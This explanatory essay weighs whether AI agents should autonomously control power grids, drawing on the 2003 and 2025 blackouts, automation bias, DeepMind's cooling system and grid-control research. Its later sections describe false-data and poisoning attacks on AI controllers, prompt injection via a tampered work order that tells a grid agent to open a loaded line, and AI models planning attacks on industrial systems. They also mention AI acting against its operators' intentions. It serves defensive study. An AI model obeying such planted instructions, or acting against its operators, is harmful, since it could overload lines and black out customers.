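# Should AI agents be given autonomous control over power grids and other critical infrastructure?

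## How power grids are controlled, and what the blackout of August 2003 showed

A power grid is the network of power stations, transmission lines and substations that supplies a region with electricity. Governments class it, along with water, transport and communications, as critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm a society. Automatic devices already do much of the work on a grid, while people in control rooms make most of the decisions that need judgement. People disagree about whether AI systems should take over some of those decisions and act on the equipment without a person approving each action. Supporters argue mainly that AI can react faster and handle more data than people can, which matters because a grid can collapse in less time than an operator needs to read a screen. Critics point to the size of the possible damage and the difficulty of checking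 in advance what a system trained on data will do in a situation its training did not cover. They also worry that operators who have stopped running the grid may not be able to take it back. Both sides find evidence in blackouts, especially the one of August 2003.

### Control at different speeds

North American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz). The frequency drops when generation falls short of demand and rises when generation exceeds it. Keeping voltage steady requires a separate balance of reactive power, the energy that builds up and collapses in the electric and magnetic fields around lines and motors. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances on a heavily loaded grid, so each area has to supply or absorb its own. Lines also have a heat limit, because a hot conductor stretches and sags towards whatever is below it.

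Protective relays are the fastest devices guarding these limits. A relay measures current and voltage on a line or generator and opens a circuit breaker when the readings look like a short circuit. It can do so in less than a tenth of a second, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Automatic load-shedding is a last resort that acts almost as fast. It cuts off blocks of customers in preset steps, generally starting when the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, so that the rest of the system can keep running. Over seconds and minutes, a control-centre program called automatic generation control raises and lowers the output of power stations to follow demand.

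Next, a system operator, the person on shift in the control room, can order some plants to produce more and others less (redispatch), switch lines in and out, or disconnect customers by hand. The operator's central rule is the "N-1 criterion", which requires that the grid always be able to lose its most important line or generator without pushing anything else past its emergency limits. After such a loss, the rules in force in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to make the system able to withstand another. The markets and schedules that set generation hour by hour work more slowly still, as does the planning that determines which lines are built.

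The fast layers of grid control are therefore already autonomous, meaning they act on equipment without a person approving each action. Utilities in the Northeast adopted automatic under-frequency load-shedding after a blackout in 1965, and nobody proposes returning relays to human control. The dispute is about the slower layer, where system operators now make decisions over minutes. A system there could have a human in the loop, who must approve an action before the system carries it out, or a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can override or stop it.

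The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, made a similar distinction, with three modes, in a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations. In decision support, a program supplies forecasts, warnings or recommendations, and the operator decides and acts. A co-pilot prepares actions for the operator to approve. In active control, the program acts on the grid directly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, presents machine learning as decision support, a source of real-time recommendations that help operators decide faster. The pressure to give AI a larger role comes from the control room. A working group of CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, listed data overload, unfamiliar operating conditions and operators' growing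 mental load among the problems that AI might ease.

Relays are an imperfect precedent for AI control of the grid. An engineer chose the relay's threshold and can say exactly which readings will trip it. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation, so it has no such rule to inspect. An AI agent plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools, so it can do far more than open one breaker. Still, fixed rules can also surprise their designers when thousands of them act on the same grid, as they did in 2003.

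### 14 August 2003

The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, and interrupted 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. Nearly all of the damage happened within a few minutes after 16:05 Eastern Daylight Time, but the Task Force found causes dating back to midday and attributed the blackout to software as much as to power lines.

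The first lapse was at the Midwest ISO, or MISO, which oversaw reliability across the region. MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that every five minutes works out the condition of the grid from thousands of measurements. An analyst fixing a fault in the program turned off the trigger that ran it automatically. He got a good result soon after 13:00, but forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. Wrong data about a line in southern Ohio then kept the program from producing a solution. MISO's early-warning tools were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04.

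FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, had worse problems. It lost a 597 MW generating unit on Lake Erie at 13:31 and did not check whether its grid could withstand the loss of another piece of equipment. Shortly after 14:14, its alarm software stalled while processing an event, and new readings piled up until they overflowed the program's buffers. No further alarms reached the control room, and FirstEnergy had not set up an alert to tell operators that the alarm software had failed.

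At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program went down. The system automatically moved the program, still stalled, to a backup server, which went down at 14:54. The IT staff received automatic pages both times. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw from the diagnostics that every process was running, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again, which they were not. The operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, at times took as long as 59 seconds, and the pens on the paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line. With the alarm program down, the alarm panel would have been silent whether the grid was healthy or failing, but the operators took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy.

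At 15:05:41 a 345-kilovolt line south of Cleveland, carrying only 44 percent of its rated load, touched an overgrown tree and tripped. Its power moved to neighbouring lines, and at 15:32:03 a second line, loaded to 88 percent of its rating, also hit a tree. A third, Star-South Canton, locked out at 15:41:35 at 93 percent. Sixteen lower-voltage 138-kilovolt lines also failed, starting at 15:39.

The operators had other information. American Electric Power, the neighbouring utility, had phoned at 14:32 about a brief trip of the Star-South Canton line, and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator answered that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings, and said in the second call, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." Nobody in the control room told the IT staff that the computers did not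 seem to be updating until 15:42. About three minutes later, the shift supervisor told a manager that it looked as if they were losing the system. Even then, nobody declared an emergency or disconnected customers.

The Task Force calculated that dropping 1,500 MW of demand in the Cleveland-Akron area before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. Operators therefore had an hour after the loss of the first big line in which they could have acted, but for most of it they lacked an accurate picture of the grid. Any scheme that relies on a human in the loop shares this weakness, because the person's approval protects the grid only if they can check its condition through a source that does not fail along with the system requesting approval. The Ohio operators had such a source in their phone calls, but they discounted what they heard because it conflicted with their screens.

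The event entered a new phase at 16:05:57, when the Sammis-Star line tripped without touching a tree. Its relay had a backup setting meant to detect faults well beyond the line's own length. On that setting, a heavy overload at low voltage gives the same reading as a distant short circuit, so the relay opened the line as designed. For about three minutes the grid still settled after each loss, but after 16:08:59 it no longer did. Surges of power swung through Michigan, New York and Ontario, relays opened line after line, and between 16:10:36 and 16:10:45 the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. This is a cascading failure, in which each lost component overloads others so that they fail in turn. The Task Force said that once a cascade has started, no human intervention can stop it.

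Defenders of autonomy can fairly cite that sentence, but the automatic devices had a mixed record that day. Relays set to respond to distant faults spread the cascade beyond Ohio and left less time to contain it. Many generators tripped to protect themselves when conditions did not require it, or before load-shedding could rebalance the area around them. However, the relays also protected expensive machines from physical damage, and local generation and fast automatic load-shedding restored the balance of supply and demand in New England, most of which kept its power. Cleveland and Akron had no automatic under-voltage load-shedding, which disconnects selected customers when local voltage stays below a threshold for a few seconds. If such a scheme had shed the same 1,500 MW, the blackout might have been limited to northern Ohio. The 2003 blackout is therefore a good argument for letting a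 simple rule with a known threshold act without human approval when seconds count, but it offers little evidence about a learned system with discretion.

### Two later collapses

US financial markets had a comparable failure on 6 May 2010, the "flash crash". WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that, by the regulators' account, an investor triggered the crash by using a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, known as E-Minis, at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Heavy trading by other programs raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. There was no single culprit, as Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, insisted in the statement *Crash Cart*. The markets had been nervous all day and buyers were already scarce. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange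 stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased and prices began to recover, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51.

In a report passage reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), regulators valued such a pause because it gives people time to reconsider and programs time to reset. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission had by then extended the idea to individual shares, with a five-minute halt after a 10 percent price swing within five minutes. Grid operators can use only part of this approach, because electricity must stay balanced continuously, while an exchange can close for five seconds and lose little. The nearest equivalent on a grid is to split it into islands or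 disconnect customers, and both do harm.

The blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, in which voltage rose too high, tests the argument for faster control on a modern grid. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, dates the first major loss of generation to 12:32:57 and the separation of the peninsula's alternating-current lines from France and Morocco to 12:33:21, 24 seconds later. Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but staff switched them by hand. About 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Operators also lacked a live view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying, pv magazine reported, a lack of information similar to that in Ohio in 2003. Some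 automation did act, but it did not help. Load-shedding started as programmed but could not stop a collapse driven by overvoltage, because disconnecting customers leaves lines lightly loaded, which raises voltage further. Many generators also had protection settings that diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, objected that reactors are static devices and cannot replace the continuous voltage control that power stations were required to provide. That is a fair point about how much the idle reactors could have done, but it also supports more automatic control, at the generators. Quicker automatic action would probably have helped, and it would not have required AI. Switching in a reactor at a set voltage is ordinary engineering, and the panel judged the remedies it recommended already technically feasible.

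### What automation leaves to people

If automation spreads from the fast layers of control, which suit machines, into the slower ones left to people, the operator becomes a supervisor. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problems with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks that writers on automation still cite. Bainbridge argued that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate what they can, leaving people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but people are poor at watching for events that hardly ever happen. Manual skill and working knowledge of the plant both decay without use. An operator who takes over after a failure also lacks the current picture of the process that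 comes from controlling it, and has to build one during the emergency. As automation becomes more reliable, its supervisors get less practice, so their employer must spend more on training that they will seldom use.

The Ohio control room is better evidence for Bainbridge's point about rare events than for the point about skill decay. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job under normal conditions. They had never experienced a major disturbance, had no simulator training, and relied on alarms to know where to look. Automation had not eroded their emergency skills, because they had never had the chance to acquire them.

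A related problem, automation bias, arises while the automation is working. It is the tendency to accept what a computer recommends, or to assume that nothing is wrong because it has raised no warning, when other evidence points the other way. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both tendencies in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which volunteers performed a simulated flight task, some with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid and some without. The volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when that advice contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be fully reliable. The participants were not grid operators, and evidence from grid control rooms remains thin. But the FirstEnergy operator who dismissed a neighbour's report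 because no alarm had sounded made the same kind of error as the volunteers who missed events the aid did not point out.

Suppose an AI co-pilot proposes 40 actions to a grid operator in each shift, and one proposal in 2,000 is dangerous. The operator will see a dangerous one about once in 50 shifts, after about 2,000 checks that took time and found nothing. The rational habit is to press "OK" without checking. The operator is then formally "in the loop", approving each action, but in practice only "on the loop", supervising the system. The organisation may still count each click as a safeguard.

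There are ways to work against these tendencies. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. The failures in Ohio point to simpler measures. FirstEnergy's control room lacked the wall map of the grid that many others had, which might have shown the lost lines at a glance. Its operators kept separate handwritten logs and had no systematic briefing at the change of shift. A signal confirming every few seconds that the alarm program was running would have exposed the first failure almost at once. The Task Force recommended better operator training, better real-time tools and tighter rules for communication in emergencies. It also asked that operators who shed load under approved guidelines be protected from liability and retaliation. An operator who expects blame for cutting off a city will hesitate to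 do it. When an AI program advises operators, its designer can have it display the measurements behind each proposal, or ask operators for their own assessment before showing its own. Trainers can insert known errors into simulator sessions to see who catches them.

Such measures can make supervision effective where control decisions take minutes, provided that someone keeps funding them through the years when nothing goes wrong. They help much less where a person would have to take over within seconds. The operator Bainbridge describes, who has not been following events, needs time to understand the plant, and the Spanish grid allowed 24 seconds. A fast AI controller therefore needs a fallback other than a person, usually conventional automation that takes control when the AI leaves its limits or someone switches it off. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built such a fallback into its system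 for cooling data centres.

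## DeepMind's data-centre cooling, and how far AI control has come on the grid

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which pumps, chillers (large refrigerating machines) and cooling towers must remove. DeepMind began by advising the people who ran this equipment at Google. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes training groups of neural networks on past sensor readings such as temperatures, power use and pump speeds. One group predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computers, which falls as less energy goes on cooling and other overheads. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to screen out recommendations that would break an operating limit. In a live test, the recommendations cut cooling energy use by 40 percent.

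Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They told DeepMind that this took too much effort and asked whether the system could make the same savings without them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that a new version was controlling the cooling directly in several Google data centres while operators supervised it.

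Every five minutes, the new system took a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors and sent it to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system chose the actions predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety limits and sent them back to the data centre, where a local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out.

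DeepMind published eight safeguards. The AI discarded any action whose effects it could not predict with confidence, and both the cloud system and the local one checked the remaining actions before they reached the equipment. While the AI was in control, the cloud and the plant stayed in constant communication, and a monitor checked for breaches of the safety limits. A breach triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to keep the equipment from jumping between settings. The conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could override the AI at any time. DeepMind also confined the AI to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

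Most of this protection came from ordinary engineering around the neural networks, so it did not depend on the networks being right. Gamble and Gao give no figures for how often the monitor or the operators had to step in, which anyone copying the design would want to know. They report that the improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later, as the networks trained on more data. This improvement was measured against the sites' performance before AI control, so it may include the effects of other changes.

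### A better test, in two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Trane, a company that makes building-management systems, on a more careful comparison. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a numerical reward which actions work best. Here, the less energy the chillers and their pumps and cooling towers used, the higher the reward.

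Every five minutes the program, BCOOLER, read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings. It generated about 100,000 candidate actions within fixed equipment limits. For each one, a group of networks predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within bounds. The spread of their predictions, σ, served as a measure of uncertainty. If a quantity had an upper limit u and the networks' average prediction was μ, BCOOLER rejected the action whenever μ + ασ was greater than u. A larger α made the program more cautious. From the remaining actions, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after a similar penalty for uncertainty. It occasionally tried an action because its effects were uncertain, to learn from the result.

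BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's effects might linger. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy on a university campus and 13 percent less in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It kept within the comfort limits about as often as the rule-based controller did. These savings are smaller than Google's, but the evidence is stronger, especially since engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trial.

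The project also ran into difficulties. The old controller had made nearly the same choices every day, so a network trained on its records learned to ignore the actions and predict from the weather and demand alone. Its predictions scored well, and engineers found the fault only when they checked how the predictions changed with each setting. Sensors drifted out of calibration, and the researchers could not guarantee that the plant would stay within limits that depended on future measurements. BCOOLER saved least on hot days with high demand, probably because equipment running near full capacity left it few options.

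There is little evidence of wide use since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues call its algorithm similar to their own. Research continues, and *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) proposes a controller for four chillers that cool nine buildings at an Australian university.

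### How far the precedent reaches

Data-centre cooling leaves time to correct mistakes. A poor setting usually wastes some energy for five minutes, the harm stays inside one building, and a thermometer shows whether something is wrong. If the AI fails, the plant can return to its old control rules while conditions have hardly changed.

A transmission grid differs on each of these points. In the Iberian blackout of 2025 there were only 24 seconds to respond, so a controller that runs every five minutes might not have acted at all. A wrong action in one region can overload lines in another. If the AI fails, the conventional automation that takes over has to work with the arrangement of lines and power stations the AI left behind, which the automation's designers may never have considered.

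Training data is perhaps the hardest problem. A grid is most dangerous when it is close to collapse, but competent operators rarely let it get there, so their records contain few examples of what works in that situation. BCOOLER's networks had a milder form of this problem because the controller they learned from rarely varied its choices. BCOOLER could overcome it by experimenting on a working chiller, but no grid operator would let a program try uncertain actions on a city's power supply.

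For slow tasks with limited consequences, such as scheduling when a battery charges, a grid operator could copy the Google system's narrow operating range, independent local check and tested fallback. But the system's energy savings alone do not show that it could manage a transmission grid in an emergency.

### Agents that run simulated grids

AI agents can't be allowed to learn by trial and error on a real grid, so RTE, the French transmission operator, started a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network". *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes the task. An agent must keep a simulated grid running as demand and generation change, without overloading its lines. It does this mainly by changing how lines connect inside substations, which sends power along different routes. This costs little, but there are so many possible combinations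 that human operators explore only a few.

The first competition, in 2019, used a grid with 20 lines and 5 generators. The 2020 grids were larger, and the one described in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) had 59 lines and 22 generators. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), about 15 entrants in one 2020 contest beat the organisers' baseline, an expert system built on hand-written rules. Baidu, Huawei, State Grid of China and the power-systems research institute Geirina took the top four places, though Baidu and Huawei had little experience of the power sector. It helped to train agents against an opponent that attacked the grid.

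These agents act without approval, and they show that learned controllers can find useful actions that fixed rules miss. But they did this only in simulation, so the Chinese teams' success does not mean that AI was running China's grid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) described research on real-time control as still at its very beginning, with methods partly tailored to particular competitions.

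Scale is still a problem. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) tests an agent inspired by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches ahead through possible moves. The test grid has 14 substations, while a model of the real western North American grid from the US national laboratory formerly called NREL has 8,387. Holding back a tenth of the scenarios for testing was good practice, but a high score on them shows only that an agent can handle new days on the same simulated grid. It is little evidence of how the agent would handle a stalled alarm program or a false reading unless someone has put those into the simulator.

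### What control rooms use

Language models have entered grid operation as assistants that help people find and interpret information. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) presents a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. An operator types a question in plain English, such as which line failures would do the most damage. The language model plans the analysis and explains the results, but conventional engineering software does the calculations, which is meant to stop the model from inventing numbers.

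The approach works well when the question has one definite answer. All six language models tested found the cheapest safe output for each generator on a standard 118-node test grid. They did less well when asked to name the five most critical lines. Five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137 percent, while GPT-5 Mini gave a different list and a worst overload of 165 percent. In another example, the software reported a successful solution although generation fell about 374 MW short of demand. GridMind pointed out the gap and suggested checks, but the example shows that even trusted software can produce wrong or misleading numbers. GridMind advises operators and has no control over equipment. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* quotes Kim as saying that it "doesn't replace operators".

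eGridGPT, from the former NREL, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, also advises. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, give alarms as one reason to build it. They estimate that operators in Texas could have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during the winter storm of 2021, against about 1,000 on an average day. They would have the AI pick out the alarms that matter and suggest responses. A digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the live grid, would then test each suggestion before a person decided. By June 2026 the laboratory had an alarm dashboard running on local computers, but Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, still listed extreme cases absent from the training data among the obstacles.

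The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry body, has a similar alarm tool called aLLarMa. Operators can ask it about alarms in ordinary language, and EPRI (2026) says the design keeps operational data separate from the language model. The 2026 version adds "basic suggested actions", a small step from explaining the grid towards telling operators what to do, but operators still carry out the actions.

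California's grid operator has gone further in daily use. It reviews more than 500 requests a day to take power stations out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that a group of AI agents now analyses over 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night and flags anomalies. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. Khuhro works for OATI, which supplies the software, so the praise calls for some caution. The account also omits how many dangerous requests the agents failed to flag. That is the most important number for safety, because reviewers who come to rely on the flags may not check the other requests carefully.

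ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses machine learning to forecast how much energy the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large, flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. In 2025 it was developing a tool to spot pricing errors, and it saw language models as supporting tools that needed expert oversight. Its obstacles were often mundane, such as scattered data, too few staff with the right training, and security standards that limit the use of cloud computing.

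None of these tools operates a switch or changes a power station's output. Commercial software does act without human approval at the edge of the grid, where the stakes are lower. Tesla's Autobidder, for instance, offers a battery's capacity in electricity markets and dispatches the battery automatically. The battery's owner can lose money on a bad trade, but the market operator decides which offers to accept, and the battery has its own protective devices.

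### The case for going further

Complexity is a stronger argument for AI control than the more familiar argument about speed, which mostly favours simple automatic devices like those that could have helped in Spain. Grids are gaining millions of small devices, such as solar panels, batteries and electric cars, and no control room could approve every adjustment to each one. Some kind of automatic control is therefore unavoidable, and a learned controller may find better combinations of adjustments than fixed rules can. One faulty home battery does little harm, but a million running the same software could make the same mistake at once, so a limit on how much power any single program can move would matter more than a person's approval.

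Khuhro reports that operators often have less experience than their predecessors, which adds to the pressure. AI can help them, but treating it as a substitute for training would be risky because, as Bainbridge's work suggests, inexperienced staff are the least able to take over when automation fails.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that sensors and AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing transmission lines, and that AI-based fault detection could shorten outages by 30 to 50 percent. It also warned that cyberattacks on utilities had tripled in four years. The benefits are large, but they mostly do not depend on autonomous control. A better estimate of how much power a line can carry is just as useful to a human operator, and a program that locates a fault saves time even though a repair crew still has to go there.

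The US Department of Energy has encouraged the use of AI on the grid while funding work on its risks. Its 2024 assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure distinguished unintended failures of AI, attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI and compromised software supply chains. In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and by July 2026 the department had announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). The Mission's grid projects include tools to support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026), but several concern planning. One, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is a model intended to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours to show where the grid can take new customers (*Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric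 Grid*). *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (ASU News, 2026) describes another planning tool. The department is also funding research to protect AI used on the grid (University of Arkansas, *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI*, 2026).

Some regulators worry about reliance on AI even when it only advises. New York audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a "growing dependency" as a risk, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

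### Proof before action

BCOOLER could reject an action only if its own networks predicted trouble. Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims for a stricter standard, requiring an AI system to prove that an action is safe before carrying it out. A world model would describe mathematically how the system being controlled behaves, a safety specification would define which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier would check the proof.

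Suppose two identical lines supply a city, each with a limit of 100 MW. In the world model, if one line trips, the other carries the whole load. The safety specification is that neither line may exceed 100 MW, even after the other has tripped. An AI agent proposes to send T megawatts to the city, but actual demand could be up to 8 MW higher than forecast. The remaining line could then carry T + 8 MW, so the plan is safe only if T is at most 92. If the agent proposes 90 MW, it can prove that the remaining line would carry at most 98 MW, and the verifier approves the plan. If it proposes 95 MW, the worst case is 103 MW, so no valid proof exists and the verifier blocks the plan, even though each line would carry only about half its limit when both are working.

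This approach is attractive because the operator does not have to trust the agent or understand how it reached its plan. The verifier can be a small, fixed program that engineers inspect, and a valid proof covers every level of demand within the stated range, including levels absent from the training data. A real grid is far harder, because voltage and reactive power also matter and thousands of lines affect one another. ARIA set aside £59 million for the programme at its launch. The programme is still researching the mathematics, software and possible applications, including energy, and does not yet have a product that a control room can install.

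The main objection is that a proof about a model of the grid may not hold for the real grid. The first big line lost in Ohio in 2003 hit a tree at 44 percent of its rated load. A verifier using the rated limit would have approved that load, and its proof would have been valid. Wrong data about which lines are in service would cause the same problem. Engineers can make the model more cautious, but the agent could then send less power. If the model of the two-line city allowed for a line failing at 44 MW, the agent could send only 36 MW instead of 92. Operators could not run a grid with such margins everywhere, so they would still have to trim trees, check measurements and keep a fallback ready for when the grid departs from the model.

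## Attacks on AI controllers, and agents that go beyond their instructions

A tree or a faulty sensor can make the real grid differ from a model of it by accident, and an attacker can do the same on purpose. Security researchers worry about attackers who deceive an AI system that controls equipment, and about attackers who use AI to break into equipment that no AI controls. Safety researchers add a third danger, that the AI itself acts against its operators' intentions without any attacker involved. The defences against these dangers differ, but people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

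### Deceiving the controller

A controller's only information about the grid is the data it receives. If an attacker makes a high voltage look low, a controller that is working correctly will raise it further. Conventional automation has this weakness too. Neural networks add to it because their output can change sharply when many readings shift slightly at once, even if no single shift looks suspicious.

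Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tested how false voltage readings affect an AI controller on a standard simulated network with 123 nodes, to which they added 20 solar installations. They used reinforcement learning to train the controller to keep every voltage within 5 percent of normal by adjusting inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries once an hour. When a simulated attacker with full knowledge of the controller could shift the readings by up to 10 percent of normal, average voltage violations per hour rose from 0.54 to 4.53. A cruder attack caused only 2.50 violations per hour, even though it pushed nearly all the readings it altered to the 10 percent limit, so choosing the direction of each change carefully did more harm than making the changes large.

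The same study tested a defence called adversarial training, which trains the controller on falsified readings. A controller trained against the stronger attack had no violations under either attack, and did slightly better than the original when the readings were genuine. One trained only against the cruder attack had 257 violations in 50 simulated days under the stronger one. The defence therefore depends on designers anticipating an attack at least as strong as the one that occurs. However, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on a small simulated grid, found that learned controllers still struggled in current adversarial settings.

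An attacker can also act earlier, by altering the data a model trains on. According to Utility Dive's summary, the US Department of Energy warned in a 2024 assessment that such poisoning could cause a model to learn the wrong pattern for normal operation. A model meant to detect wear in oil and gas equipment might then never report that anything needs maintenance. Operators could assume from the lack of warnings that nothing was wrong, as they did in Ohio in 2003.

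AI agents built on language models have a further weakness called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 78 papers on these attacks and defences against them. The attacks work because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) gives the example of a tampered work order with an instruction to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The agent's resulting command would be correctly formatted but could overload other lines or cut off part of the grid.

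Industrial documents may be an effective route for such attacks. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), researchers planted instructions in documents for six industrial tasks, including procurement, quality inspection and predictive maintenance. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1 percent). Those meant to falsify the model's output worked best, succeeding 97 percent of the time in predictive maintenance. None of the tasks involved moving equipment, but a grid agent would have to read maintenance records to know which lines are safe to use. If a record were falsified, a person asked to approve the agent's plan might be looking at a summary of that same record.

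### Checks outside the AI

Filters that search for suspicious text are a weak defence, because an attacker can reword the instruction. Rafy proposes checking the agent's action instead. The agent may propose only a few types of command, such as changing a generator's output or opening a line. A separate program with no language model then simulates the command's effect on the grid. It releases the command only if the simulation predicts that the grid will stay in one piece, no line or generator will exceed its limit, and power cuts to customers will stay within a set limit. Otherwise the program withholds the command and alerts a person or another controller.

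Rafy tested this on a simulated grid with 14 nodes and 20 lines. A stand-in for a compromised agent, programmed to choose dangerous actions most of the time, made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 attacks. A check on the format of the commands let all 421 through, a text filter let through 210, and the physical check let through none. The stand-in was not a language model, so these results don't show how often attackers would fool a real one. Rafy also points out that the physical check's perfect score was expected because it used the same model of the grid as the program that labelled actions unsafe.

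The more useful experiment tested the check with wrong information. When the true limits of the lines were 20 percent below those in the model, the check accepted 30 percent of the unsafe actions. Even with a 5 percent error in the limits, it accepted 10 percent. Errors of up to 20 percent in the measured demand at each node had less effect. The check then accepted 5.6 percent of the unsafe actions, partly because errors at different nodes cancelled out. The experiment tested only single commands, not sequences of commands that are harmless alone but unsafe together, and it left out voltage limits and cascading failures.

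Such a check is still useful because it limits what an attacker can do with words. An attacker who can also falsify measurements can mislead both the agent and the check, so the check needs its own sensors, on separate wiring and preferably from a different manufacturer. Protective relays on each line already work this way, though they protect equipment rather than the balance of the whole grid.

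Another common defence is a one-way link, a device that lets data leave the control network and physically blocks anything from coming back. An AI outside that network can read the state of the grid and advise people, and an attacker who takes it over still cannot send a command. However, an AI with autonomous control has to send commands, so the company that installs it must open the path that the device blocks. Developers can also isolate the text an agent reads from the part of its software that decides what to do, but according to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, this can make agents much less useful on complex tasks.

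No known defence stops every attack. Saman Zonouz, whose laboratory has tricked AI systems with manipulated data, argues in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) that the goal should be a grid that keeps running safely after its AI has failed or been compromised. That is a demanding standard for autonomous control. DeepMind's fallback only had to handle an AI that stopped or left its limits. A fallback against attack must also handle an AI that has spent an hour putting the grid into the worst state its limits allow.

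### AI in the hands of attackers

Attackers can use AI against the grid even if operators give it no control. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published tests of whether AI models could plan attacks on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the ten models produced a successful attack plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one reached 36.2 percent and the best American one 5.2 percent. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which asked for a complete plan.

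The models planned these attacks but did not carry them out, and the researchers gave them information about the targets. Frenos also withheld the models' names, which makes the results hard to compare with other tests. But its co-founder Harry Thomas said the software guiding the models was fairly simple and better tools could have raised their scores.

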